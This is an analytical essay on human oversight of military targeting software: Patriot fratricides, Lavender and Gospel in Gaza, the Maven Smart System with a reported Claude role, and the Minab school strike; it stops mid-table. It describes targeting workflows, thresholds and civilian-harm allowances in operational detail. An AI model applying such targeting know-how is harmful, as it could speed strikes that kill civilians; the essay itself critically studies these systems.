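Hawley and colleagues estimated that a US officer could qualify for a Patriot control station in about eight months and an enlisted soldier in nine. An Israeli officer needed at least 31 months, and US civilian air traffic controllers needed 28 to 40. Their report gives no error rates for Israeli crews, so the comparison shows only that other organisations thought similar work needed much longer preparation.

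Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is, in practice, fully automated. But he also says it is unreasonable to expect people to reliably supervise a complex automated system, which suggests that training can only partly solve the problem. He would still keep the automatic mode, because a large missile attack could overwhelm people who had to approve every shot.

### What the Army changed

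After the F/A-18 was shot down, the quickest remedy was to require specific approval for every Patriot shot, even in self-defence. The Air Force, which controlled the batteries, imposed this rule. It protected aircraft, but ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for a battery to request approval. Patriot did not fire again in that campaign, and no more ballistic missiles came that required it to, so the rule was not tested. It was still in force in 2017.

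Mode 4 had already failed in many exercises. The Defense Science Board wanted the Pentagon to repair it, set up safe return corridors for aircraft and give operators more control. The British commander who reviewed the Tornado inquiry asked for an IFF check with a controller after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure.

The Army rewrote Patriot's software and tried out a larger battalion control centre, modelled on a warship's, in place of two people in a van. Hawley reports that friendly-fire engagements and the conditions that lead to them were still "all-too-frequent" in the operational test. The unit's preparation for the test had gone badly, so it is unclear how much of the problem came from the new design and how much from the training.

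By 2017, according to Hawley, the Army had accepted that Patriot is sometimes wrong. Instructors taught trainees to question its classifications and went over incidents like those of 2003 with them. But courses were not much longer, and the Army still moved people to other jobs before they became proficient. The same sorts of errors recurred in tests of new software, particularly when events departed from the script. Hawley gives no error rates, so his account doesn't show whether these errors had become rarer.

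### Patriot and Aegis

The Navy's Aegis has automatic functions similar to Patriot's, including firing without further human input. Kahn and colleagues use the two systems to show that organisations can handle similar technology very differently. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot. On Aegis ships, several qualified sailors helped identify a track and could do so manually even in an autonomous mode, and Navy instructors warned them that IFF equipment might malfunction. Kahn and colleagues describe the Army as biased towards the system and the Navy as biased towards the human, and cite the downing of Flight 655 as proof that the Navy's approach had its own risks.

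The contrast is real but less clear than this suggests. The Navy training manual quoted in the study dates from 1991, three years after Flight 655, so it is weak evidence of what the *Vincennes* crew had learned. Hawley and colleagues describe more than ten years of Navy research after that accident, which led to recommendations for training in adaptive decisions and teamwork. Some of the Navy's caution may therefore have resulted from the accident. Even under the manual, crews "must assume that the contact is an enemy" if time is short and the correct IFF reply does not come, which is much the same assumption that a Patriot crew made about the Tornado.

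Aegis and Patriot also differ in their controls. Aegis crews can automate IFF checks, identification and firing separately, while Patriot's automatic mode gave operators few ways to intervene. What looks like better Navy doctrine may partly depend on controls that Patriot lacked. *Machine Failing* (2024) argues that a better Army culture could not have prevented the Patriot malfunction, which it blames on a disconnect between the Army's users and the software contractors.

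That convincingly explains the false tracks, since training cannot stop software from displaying a fighter as a missile. It explains less well why Alpha Battery, with a similar false track on its screen, held its fire on the same night that Echo launched. Alpha's officers had more time, but they also used it to check the data. The software and the faulty IFF largely determined how often crews faced a false missile, while training, doctrine and the time available affected how often they fired at one. Riggs reports hundreds of false tracks during the war, and crews that correctly rejected 99% of 300 false tracks would still fire at three.

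## Israel's Lavender and Gospel systems in Gaza

Lavender and Gospel are AI decision-support systems that the Israeli military has used in Gaza, in the war that began after Hamas-led militants killed around 1,200 people in Israel on 7 October 2023. Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, proposes buildings and other sites as targets. Lavender scores people on how likely they are to belong to an armed group. Patriot crews hurried because they believed a missile was incoming, but officers who used Lavender said the pressure to work quickly came from superiors who wanted more targets.

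### What the two systems do

Both systems draw on a large store of intelligence, including intercepted calls and messages, aerial images, phone records and social media. A Washington Post investigation (December 2024, reprinted in the NZ Herald) describes Gospel as an umbrella system fed by hundreds of algorithms. One algorithm searched thousands of satellite photographs for a fabric that Hamas used to hide the digging for buried rockets. A former officer said that such tools cut a week's work to 30 minutes. Analysts vet the targets Gospel proposes, and a senior officer adds those that pass to a "target bank". Aviv Kohavi, a former chief of staff, said that analysts used to find 50 new targets a year in Gaza and that the machine produced 100 a day. Gospel proposes tunnels and other military sites as targets and, according to Human Rights Watch (2024), also the family homes of suspected militants.

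*‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli-Palestinian news site +972 Magazine, first revealed the system to the public. It was based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war. They said the system gave almost everyone in Gaza a rating from 1 to 100.

Human Rights Watch believes that Lavender, or a tool built on the same technology, uses "positive-unlabelled learning". Developers label people whom the military already considers militants and leave everyone else unlabelled. The program finds features that the labelled people share and rates others by how closely they match. Being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant can raise a person's score, as can frequently changing phones or addresses, which civilians in a war also do.

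A list of known militants can help developers estimate how many militants the program misses. Someone has to investigate a sample of the marked people by other means to find out how many civilians it wrongly marks. The scores also depend on who was on the original list. One of Abraham's sources, who had worked with the team that trained Lavender, said the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers.

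### From score to strike

The officers' account mostly covers the first weeks of the war and concerns men whom the military suspected of being junior militants. They said that in earlier wars the military had marked only senior commanders for attack in their homes, after an officer cross-checked the evidence on each one. After 7 October it treated every member of Hamas's military wing as a target regardless of rank. That meant tens of thousands of people, too many for analysts to investigate by hand.

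Lavender supplied the scores, and officers chose the threshold above which a person became a potential target. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," an officer from Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, said of such a system in a 2023 lecture. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said his colleagues attacked at a lower threshold on days when targets ran short, because superiors were shouting for more. At its peak the system marked about 37,000 people, but B. said the number changed constantly with the definition of a Hamas operative. Under a broad definition, the system began to mark police officers and civil defence staff.

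Lowering the threshold can also change the error rate. In a hypothetical case, a high threshold marks 20,000 people, 10% of them wrongly. Officers then lower it, which adds 17,000 people with weaker scores, 30% of them wrongly. The list of 37,000 now contains 7,100 errors, or about 19%, with the same software. Someone who had tested only the first threshold would still think the rate was 10%.

About two weeks into the war, according to Abraham's sources, intelligence staff checked several hundred of Lavender's results by hand and judged 90% of them correct. Commanders then approved sweeping use of the system. For junior suspects, officers no longer had to look at the underlying intelligence or find out why Lavender had marked someone. Because the armed groups have no women in their ranks, officers only had to confirm that the target was a man, often by listening to his voice. B. said he spent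 20 seconds on each target and added nothing "apart from being a stamp of approval".

Other software, including a program called "Where's Daddy?", tracked the marked men's phones and alerted an officer when they came home. One source said he added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the military uses a tool with this function but did not confirm its technical details.

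The military then estimated how many civilians a strike would endanger. Abraham's sources say a program took the number of people who had lived in a house before the war and reduced it by the share of the neighbourhood's residents thought to have left. If half were thought to have left, a house of ten counted as five, even if displaced families had moved in. The Post describes a similar tool that relied on phones connecting to a nearby mast. It marked a building green at or below 25% of its normal occupancy, and it missed small children and anyone whose phone had run out of power.

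According to a yearbook article from IEMed (2025), a Mediterranean research institute, the military also had software called Fire Factory for planning air strikes quickly. But the officers attributed the choice of weapon to policy. They said the military used unguided bombs on junior suspects to save expensive ones, and allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each suspect. A bomb could fall hours after the alert. In one case, officers knew a man was at home at 8 p.m., and the air force bombed the house at 3 a.m. By then he had moved elsewhere with his family, but two other families with children were in the building. The sources said the military had also dropped the usual check on who had died in strikes on junior suspects, so it had no routine way to learn how often this happened.

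### Testimony and denial

The Israeli military rejects much of this account. In a statement to the Guardian, *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), it called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence. It denied using AI to identify militants or predict who is one. It also denied having a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

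Two months later the Israel Defense Forces (IDF, 2024) published an outline of its procedure, which it last updated in October 2026. Under this procedure, an analyst may use Lavender or Gospel to find relevant material but must examine the evidence independently, and neither tool may be the sole basis for choosing a target. An authorised intelligence officer must then approve the target. Finally, an operational commander decides whether to strike, after an assessment of the military advantage and civilian harm expected from that attack.

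These are the rules, while Abraham's sources describe what people did during weeks when, they say, the army relaxed its requirements. Both accounts could be partly true. The IDF's description of the software is harder to accept. The Unit 8200 lecturer described a system that rates people by how closely they resemble known militants, and three people told the Post that Lavender scored people in this way. The IDF now stresses that Gospel cannot generate targets on its own. Yet in a statement quoted by the Northeast Herald, the IDF described Gospel as using "automatic tools to produce targets at a fast pace", though it also mentioned a human researcher who receives the recommendation.

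The Post reported, based on documents and interviews with more than a dozen people, that vetting a recommendation took between three minutes and five hours. At the start of the war, the military began requiring one piece of human-derived intelligence, rather than two, to confirm a Lavender prediction. One soldier said that poorly trained colleagues in the Gaza division sometimes attacked people without confirming the predictions. Another person said that at certain times the only confirmation required was that the target was male.

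Former senior officials said that intelligence reports for top commanders did not distinguish an algorithm's findings from an analyst's. One official doubted that even the people preparing the reports knew which were which. The *Vincennes* crew had a similar problem with the "F-14" label on their screen.

In 2026, more witnesses came forward in Abraham's documentary *NAZA*, which is named after a Hebrew military acronym for collateral damage and features 24 anonymous soldiers and officers. One of them said the military had approved the killing of 500 people for a single target. Ben Kimon (2026) reported in *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film* that the military denied this, and also denied that AI selected targets and that it had ignored the outcomes of strikes. Akram-Boshar (2026) reported in *Netanyahu Orders Investigation and Prosecution of Israeli Soldiers in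 NAZA* that the prime minister then told the authorities to identify and prosecute the people interviewed.

The film adds testimony, but it comes from the journalist who broke the original story, so it is weaker confirmation than a separate investigation would be. The threat of prosecution also gives other witnesses a reason to stay silent. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a 2024 commentary for the London defence institute RUSI, pointed out that outsiders cannot fully verify the claims without access to the systems, which is still true.

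### How short were the checks?

The 20-second check has become the best-known claim about Lavender. In a footnote to *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn and colleagues call it "likely incorrect" that operators had only seconds to decide on a strike. They think Lavender's use reflected the confidence levels Israeli commanders had accepted under their rules of engagement. They cite the Post's investigation.

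The 20-second figure comes from one officer, B., describing his own work on junior suspects. The Post reported a range of three minutes to five hours, so 20 seconds was not the general rule. B. also said that collateral damage still had to be examined before a bombing was approved, so his 20 seconds covered one stage of the decision, and the Post's three minutes may have covered more.

B.'s testimony also supports the point about commanders. He describes superiors who demanded targets, a threshold that moved to meet the demand, and an error rate the army knowingly accepted. An officer who approves a name under those orders isn't necessarily showing automation bias, since he may distrust the machine and still follow his commanders' decision.

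But the Post also reported checks that confirmed only a target's sex, and attacks with no confirmation. Its article is good evidence that seconds-long checks were not standard practice, though it does little to show that they never happened. The two explanations can also both be true, because commanders who have accepted a 10% error rate for junior suspects have little reason to have an analyst spend hours on each one.

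The timing is uncertain too. Abraham's sources said Lavender's sweeping use was approved about two weeks into the war, but one of them said the mass bombing of junior suspects lasted only for the first week or two. Most likely, for a period of unknown length, some officers spent seconds on each check while others took minutes or hours. Nobody has published how many targets received each kind of check.

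### Errors in a list of 37,000 names

If the reported figures are right, they are enough to calculate what the human check had to achieve. The calculation uses the number of names on the list, not the number of deaths, because nobody has published how many of the marked people the air force attacked.

At a 10% error rate, 3,700 of the 37,000 names would be wrong. Reviewing the whole list at 20 seconds per name would take about 206 hours. The Post reports that about 300 soldiers staffed the military's target centre, so the review would take 41 minutes each if they split it evenly. Spending three minutes on each name would take each soldier about six hours, which looks feasible even though they also had to vet Gospel's proposals. Spending five hours on each name would take all 300 about eleven weeks, working eight hours every day.

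The benefit depends on how many errors the reviewers catch. The table assumes that they see every name and never reject a correct one.

| Share of errors caught | Wrong names removed | Wrong names left | Error rate of the remaining list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 370 | 3,330 | 9.1% |
| 50% | 1,850 | 1,850 | 5.3% |
| 90% | 3,330 | 370 | 1.1% |

No figures show which row is closest to what happened. Checking the target's sex can reveal that a militant has given his phone to his wife, but not that the system has marked a man by mistake. Listening for longer doesn't help with that error unless the reviewer also compares the man's voice with a recording of the right person.

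Reviewers would need different information to catch each of the other errors that Abraham's sources describe. B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes arose when a militant had passed his phone to a son, a brother or another man. A reviewer could detect this with a recent photograph or voice sample of the person now using the phone. If two people share a name and nickname, the reviewer needs an identity number or an address. Police officers, civil defence workers and militants' relatives can have communication patterns like a militant's, so the reviewer needs to know what they do and what they talk about. A source that doesn't depend on the same phone helps in every case.

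The Post reports that soldiers used facial recognition to compare real-time photographs of people in their homes with pictures in the Lavender database. The matches seemed accurate, so this check could catch cases where a phone had changed hands. But a photograph can't show whether someone is still an active member of an armed group, and some soldiers worried that nobody was confirming this.

### A wrong score, an empty check or a permissive policy

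The score can be wrong because of poor data, loose training labels or misunderstood language. The Post reports that Hamas members used the Arabic word for watermelon as code for a bomb, and that the software could not distinguish those conversations from ones about fruit. The 90% accuracy figure is also imprecise. If the sample contained 300 names, the error rate could be anywhere from roughly 7% to 13% by chance alone, or about 2,400 to 5,000 wrong names out of 37,000.

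A bigger problem is that, in Abraham's account, the staff counted a result as correct if the person was affiliated with Hamas, which also ran Gaza's government and police. They might therefore have counted a police officer with no military role as a correct result. If so, the share of marked people who were not fighters could have been well above 10%.

Alternatively, the score may be reasonably good but the human check adds no information. The officer who listens for a male voice is formally in the loop, but he catches almost none of the errors. More time would not help him much unless he also had evidence from another source, so the reported cut from two human-derived sources to one, and sometimes none, matters more than the number of seconds he spends on the check.

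The policy can fail even when the score and the check are both sound. Even if every marked man was a junior militant, a limit of 15 or 20 civilians for each would have permitted far more civilian than militant deaths. The evidence on this point is the strongest of the three because it doesn't rest on Abraham's sources alone. In *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians*, the New York Times examined military orders and verified them with officers who knew their content. It found that the military had widened the range of targets, raised the number of civilians whom officers could endanger in each attack, and removed a limit on the daily total. The IDF maintains that it does not strike when the expected civilian harm is excessive, which is the test under the laws of war.

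Some of the officers defended relying on Lavender. One argued that an army at war cannot spend an analyst's time on every junior militant and must accept the machine's errors. B. said he trusted a statistical system more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. He may have been right, but nobody has published an error rate for human analysts in the same weeks to compare. Even a lower error rate can produce more errors if the list is much longer. Under the old procedure, with a few dozen senior commanders on the list, a 10% error rate would have meant a handful of wrong names.

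Sources disagree about how much the software contributed to the scale of the bombing. In *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, Ben Daniel (2026) argues that Israel could not have killed on this scale without it. He cites a newspaper account of a cabinet meeting held about 48 hours into the war, at which Netanyahu asked why the air force had struck 1,500 targets and not 5,000. The chief of staff replied that the army didn't have 5,000 approved targets. Netanyahu said that he didn't care about targets and wanted buildings brought down, which suggests that he might have pressed for heavy bombing even without a list. But two people familiar with the operation told the Post that the target bank did run low and that Gospel refilled it quickly enough for the campaign to continue without a break.

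## The Maven Smart System and US targeting

Lavender and Gospel mainly produce lists of people and places to attack. The Maven Smart System, which US forces used in the 2026 war against Iran, covers more of the targeting cycle. On one map, a user can find an object, make it a target, choose a weapon, request approval for the strike and look at the damage afterwards. US officials have demonstrated the system in public and given Congress figures about it, but nearly all the figures are about speed and volume. There is little public evidence of how often the system is right or how often people catch its mistakes.

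### From drone video to a single map

The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 because its drones recorded more video than analysts could watch. In a *Written Statement for the Record* for a House subcommittee, Cameron Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, recalls analysts who spent sixteen hours a day searching the footage for small anomalies. The first software flagged objects of interest so that analysts knew where to look. Google helped build it but withdrew in 2018 after employees protested, and Palantir, a US data-analysis company, became the main contractor.

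An explainer from the Washington research institute CSIS, *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, distinguishes between two things now called "Maven". One is a whole Pentagon programme, which includes software that recognises objects in images. The other is the Maven Smart System, the platform that shows users those results alongside radar, intercepted signals, documents and the positions of friendly forces.

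Much of the platform was developed during Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises run by the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes soldiers and programmers working together in 90-day cycles, starting with simulations and ending with units firing live rounds at practice targets. They added satellite images, a way to send requests up the chain of command and a store of damage assessments. The general who championed the project judged its progress by how efficient targeting became, which may be why most of the published evidence also measures efficiency.

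### What each kind of software contributes

Maven uses computer vision for its original job. Models trained on images find and label objects such as vehicles in drone or satellite pictures, and each possible target appears on the user's screen in a yellow box. Officials have shown this part of the system in public.

Maven's ordinary database software gets less attention than its computer vision but probably saves more work. Stanley told Congress that the best computer vision models "mean nothing inside a broken workflow". In 2024, the version of Maven at US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 sources of data. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first led Project Maven, said that analysts used to spend 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. Once the data are in one place, much of the remaining work is routine. For example, the software can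 use aircraft positions and some arithmetic to find which aircraft can reach a target in time with enough fuel.

The contribution of language models, which work with text, is much less certain. Palantir announced in November 2024 that it would bring Anthropic's language model, Claude, to classified networks, and CSIS reports that Claude has powered Maven's language functions. Palantir's chief executive confirmed in March 2026 that the company's products were integrated with Anthropic's. Unpublished Palantir documents that CSIS reviewed describe tools for asking questions about uploaded documents and for building assistants. A former Maven technology chief said that language models can find patterns across thousands of detections and help analysts develop courses of action.

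Accounts differ on how close this comes to choosing targets. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that commanders can use Maven with Claude to generate lists of targets by type and rank them by strategic importance. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) says that Claude scans and summarises documents, and that language models are not yet capable of making targeting decisions. Both could be right, since a program can sort targets that people have already chosen. Stanley testified that Maven sped up the Iran campaign but didn't name any language model, so the evidence for Claude's part in the war comes from press reports.

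Even a summary can affect who gets attacked, and it takes longer to check than a yellow box on an image. An analyst can compare the box with the picture underneath in seconds. If a summary leaves out a line saying that a barracks is now a clinic, the analyst can find the omission only by reading the documents the summary was supposed to replace.

The Pentagon has since ordered its suppliers to remove Claude, after Anthropic refused to drop limits on the model's use. SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have agreed to provide models for classified networks, but CSIS could not establish which of these models, if any, would run inside Maven.

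### A target's path across the screen

Stanley demonstrated the system in March 2026. DefenseScoop's *DOD components face 'aggressive' timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) quotes him describing how an object becomes a formal detection: "left click, right click, left click." The table combines the demonstration with the accounts by Probasco, CSIS and Albergotti.

| Stage | What the software does | What a person does |
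|---|---|---|
| Detection | Boxes and labels an object | Checks the label and moves the object into the targeting workflow |
| Vetting | Shows images, signals and other data on one map | Checks the intelligence and may ask for a closer comparison of images |
| Weapon matching | Ranks available aircraft and other weapons by distance, time and fuel | Picks an option |
| Approval | Passes the request up the chain of command | Approves or refuses it |
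| Strike and assessment | Sends the order, shows live sensor feeds, stores damage reports | Carries out the strike and judges the result |

People are in the loop at several points in this process. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, promised in a statement quoted by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". Outsiders have little means of checking this. NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used* reports that Mike Rogers, who chairs the House Armed Services Committee, said Congress lacked the detail to know whether a person always approves a strike, and that he wasn't looking for that detail.

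Albergotti's sources say that reviewers look over planned targets in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they notice an anomaly, they can choose to have computer vision compare older and newer satellite images, pixel by pixel, to look for changes. This order seems backwards, because software is good at spotting small changes that a tired reviewer would miss, but it runs only after the reviewer has noticed something. Running the comparison on every target would produce some false alarms, but the check would no longer depend on a reviewer first suspecting a problem.

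Neither CSIS nor DefenseScoop mentions a legal review or an estimate of civilian harm in describing the demonstration. Both may happen elsewhere, and a former senior defence official told DefenseScoop that the video did not show everything the platform does. The system shows users different information depending on their role and security clearance, so an approving officer may not have the same evidence on screen as the analyst who nominated the target.

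### Twenty people instead of two thousand

The best-known evidence for Maven comes from Probasco, who interviewed people in the 18th Airborne Corps and watched an exercise in 2023. She found that about 20 people using the system could match the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 staff from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Many regard that cell as the most efficient in US military history.

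The result is impressive, but it comes from exercises, and she deliberately left operational details out of her paper, so readers cannot tell which measures of performance the two cells shared. Cukor's remark gives a rough idea of what such a reduction could mean. If 2,000 people spent 3% of their time on analysis, they did the work of 60 full-time analysts. Even if software collected all the data, a cell of 20 would have only a third of that analysis time, so software would also have to do some of the analysis, or people would have to do less of it. This is only an illustration, because Cukor was not talking about that cell and many of its staff had other jobs.

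According to figures that became public in 2024, Maven correctly identified objects about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for the corps's analysts. Its rate fell below 30% in bad conditions. Its training images came largely from deserts, and it did worse elsewhere. The percentages don't separate objects the software missed, such as a launcher that can still fire, from objects it mislabelled, such as a lorry marked as a possible target that a person then has to reject.

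These figures are now out of date. Probasco describes soldiers noticing that an algorithm performed worse when the weather changed and working with its developers to improve it, and CSIS says that performance has improved dramatically since 2024. But no comparable test from 2025 or 2026 appears to be public. CSIS also claims that Maven speeds up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", which may be true, but CSIS gives no error rates to support the claim.

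In February 2024, the US carried out dozens of strikes in Iraq and Syria, and a report carried by Newswav describes Abdul-Rahman as the first known civilian killed in strikes acknowledged to have involved AI. According to Tech Policy Press, when the Pentagon was pressed about civilian deaths in the Iraq strikes, it said it could not determine whether AI had played a part. If the military doesn't record which targets the software helped to find, it can't compare the error rate for those targets with the rate for others.

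The newer figures measure speed. An anonymous official quoted by CSIS said that computer vision had made targeting ten times faster and that language models added a further fivefold gain. Such gains can put more pressure on human vetting even if nobody shortens it on purpose. Suppose that finding a target takes 50 minutes and vetting it takes ten. If software makes the first step 50 times faster, the total falls from an hour to 11 minutes, ten of which are vetting. A commander who then wants more speed can get it almost only by shortening the vetting.

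### A thousand targets in a day

The US air campaign against Iran, Operation Epic Fury, began on 28 February 2026. CSIS reports that US forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. It says this is ten times what was possible before Maven but doesn't name the earlier campaign used for comparison. One missile that day hit a girls' school in the town of Minab. By early April, US forces had struck more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, according to a White House count cited by Klare, including more than 2,000 command posts, 1,500 air-defence targets and 1,450 industrial sites. That averages about 340 targets a day, roughly a third of the first day's total.

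A thousand targets in 24 hours is an average of one every 86 seconds. Reviewers could spend longer than that on each target, because many people can review targets at the same time. If 20 reviewers were on duty at all times, each target could get about 29 minutes of one reviewer's time.

Preparing targets in advance also gives reviewers more time. Albergotti's sources say that Central Command maintains a list of fixed targets, compiled by the US over decades and scrutinised by military lawyers. Most of the first day's targets may have come from this list, in which case staff would only have had to confirm them shortly before the strike. The table shows how much time this makes available if one reviewer handles each target. The share of new targets is an assumption, because the Pentagon has not published it.

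| Reviewers on duty at all times | All 1,000 reviewed on the day | All 1,000 reviewed over the previous 48 hours | Only 200 new targets reviewed on the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 min 26 s | 2 min 53 s | 7 min 12 s |
| 20 | 29 min | 58 min | 2 h 24 min |
| 100 | 2 h 24 min | 4 h 48 min | 12 h |

If every target needs an analyst, a lawyer and a weapons planner, 60 people must be on duty instead of 20 for each specialist to have 29 minutes per target. Approval is harder to divide. If one commander spent three hours on a plan with 1,000 targets, each target would get 11 seconds. The commander would in effect be approving the staff's process, along with the few targets the staff had flagged as doubtful.

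Target information prepared years in advance also goes out of date. An analyst could have spent a week studying a building in 2015 and got everything right, but different people may be inside it in 2026. Reviewers have to catch any changes in the final check before a strike, and they have the most targets to review in the days before a large opening attack.

The Army has aimed for a much faster tempo than that of the first day. Probasco reports that its leaders wanted units to make 1,000 high-quality decisions in an hour, counting decisions to dismiss a target as well as to attack it. That is one decision every 3.6 seconds. If a cell of 20 people shared the work evenly, each would have 72 seconds per decision.

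It is also unclear how many of the 13,000 targets Maven found. Stanley says his office's systems "enabled" the strikes, which could mean anything from detecting a missile launcher to displaying a base that had been on a list for twenty years. Albergotti's sources say the military mainly uses AI to identify unknown or moving targets. The former official who spoke to DefenseScoop rejected the idea that AI was running the war, but thought the public demonstration made that conclusion easy to reach.

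### The case for speed

The military's argument starts with the amount of data. A satellite company's technology chief told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a day of its images. Without software, nobody would look at most of the material, including images that might show civilians near a target. Stanley points out that people also get tired and miss things.

The other part of the argument is that acting faster gives an advantage over the enemy. Military planners often describe combat as a repeated cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, and according to a report carried by KTVZ, the side that completes the cycle faster has the advantage. Cooper said that AI tools help leaders make "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". According to Klare, US officials made a similar argument about Iran, saying that rapid strikes stopped its forces from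 rebuilding what they had lost. *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI* (Lee, 2026) quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth listing targeting cycles among the areas where AI gives an advantage.

This argument is convincing for a mobile launcher, which may be gone in ten minutes, but weaker for a building that has stood in the same place for decades. Commanders may still want to hit many buildings at once, before the enemy can empty them, but they can take time to vet the targets beforehand.

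Official claims about speed tend to blur this distinction. Stanley testified that Maven and a related data platform cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds", but also that the time needed to synchronise targeting in Central Command's region fell from weeks to hours. These figures presumably describe different tasks. Searching data or ranking weapons could plausibly take seconds, but if the whole path from detection to approval were that fast, Cooper's human decision-makers would have almost nothing to do.

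### How far the system has spread

By March 2026, every US combatant command used Maven, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). Stanley told Congress in May that Maven had more than 50,000 users, up from about 20,000 a year earlier. CSIS had estimated roughly 80,000 from Palantir's claim that the number doubled every six months, so growth seems to have been slower than the company suggested. In 2025, the Pentagon raised the ceiling on Palantir's contract from $480 million to nearly $1.3 billion.

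On 9 March 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered officials to make Maven a "program of record" by the end of September. This status gives a system its own line in the defence budget and a permanent office, but does not oblige anyone to use it. The Marine Corps made Maven available to all its commands (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*), but this does not oblige them to use it either. *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026) dates the wider licensing to 1 October.

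Staff may have limited choice about whether to rely on Maven. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes the Pentagon's AI chief as saying in September that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data. Once the alternatives are gone, an analyst who distrusts Maven has no other system to compare it with.

Probasco said in DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026) that Maven still had no formalised training, because the armed services usually organise it only after a system becomes a program of record. Patriot crews did have courses, though these were inadequate. A former senior defence official also told DefenseScoop that becoming a program of record could turn Maven from a platform for sharing information into one for commanding forces. The official feared that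 the military might start "doing targeting off of it" instead of having people review its proposals.

### Objections in Congress

The House of Representatives' Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission held a hearing on these concerns, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), on 16 September 2026. The hearing notice raised accountability, civilian protection and the "erosion of meaningful human control". The five listed witnesses came from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, a governance institute and a university ethics centre. None came from the Pentagon or Palantir, whose staff could have answered questions about how reviewers work.

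Witnesses told the commission that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). Just Security makes a similar argument about automation bias and cites Lavender as an example.

Retired Air Force general David Deptula told Task & Purpose that the critical distinction is between AI that supports the process of attacking a target and AI that controls it. By that standard, Maven only supports the process, but so did Lavender, even when people spent just 20 seconds checking a target. The distinction is useful only if someone also measures what the people in the process contribute. The Pentagon could do this by testing Maven's reviewers with known false targets and publishing the results.

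Some lawmakers want firmer rules on AI targeting. The House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defence bill would extend the Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons to software for planning missions and selecting targets, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. A separate bipartisan bill, described in Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026), would for five years require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source, except in missile defence.

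The verification rule would help most with software errors, such as labelling a bus as a launcher, and less with errors in the records that people keep. An outdated database entry is a non-AI source, so it can confirm a target that no longer exists.

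## The strike on the Minab school, 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The US military meant to strike a Revolutionary Guard naval base next door, but its target records still listed the school as part of that base. Staff used the Maven Smart System to compile the day's target list, and people approved the strike.

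The Pentagon has not published its inquiry. Almost everything known about the causes comes from unnamed officials who spoke to CNN, Bloomberg and other news organisations, and some of those officials may have wanted to defend their own part in the strike.

### The school and the dead

Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian deaths in war, reconstructed the morning from survivors' accounts and Iranian news reports. The school closed once the war began, and teachers stayed to hand the children over to their families. Many parents said they had half an hour or less between the first notice and the strike. The first missile hit between about 11:16 and 11:20. A Red Crescent doctor said that staff then moved pupils into the prayer room, and that the second missile hit that part of the building.

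Reported death tolls differ. In *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, Cohen quotes Iranian state media as reporting that 168 children and 14 adults were killed, a total of 182. In April, however, the county prosecutor revised an earlier total of 168 down to 156: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician and a six-month-old foetus. Someone may therefore have arrived at 182 by mistaking the earlier total for the number of children.

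Airwars later identified at least 157 dead by name, including 123 children aged 13 or younger. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), a UN fact-finding mission gave the same two figures. These figures are the best supported, because Airwars looked for sources independent of Iranian officials. The school taught boys on the ground floor and girls upstairs, although most reports describe it as a girls' school. The prosecutor counted 73 boys and 47 girls among the dead pupils.

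### How the record went out of date

The school stands on land that once belonged to the base. The table compares changes at the site with what happened to the US record. It draws on a Washington Post satellite image analysis published in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), CNN's reporting as relayed in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), and Bloomberg's findings as summarised in Erfan's *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026).

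| Date | At the site | In US records |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | School building and base share one compound | Compound listed as military, probably by this time |
| 2015–16 | New walls and separate entrances divide them | No correction |
| 2017–18 | Play area, football pitch and brightly painted walls | No correction |
| 2019 | School in use | An analyst notes the changes in a separate tool |
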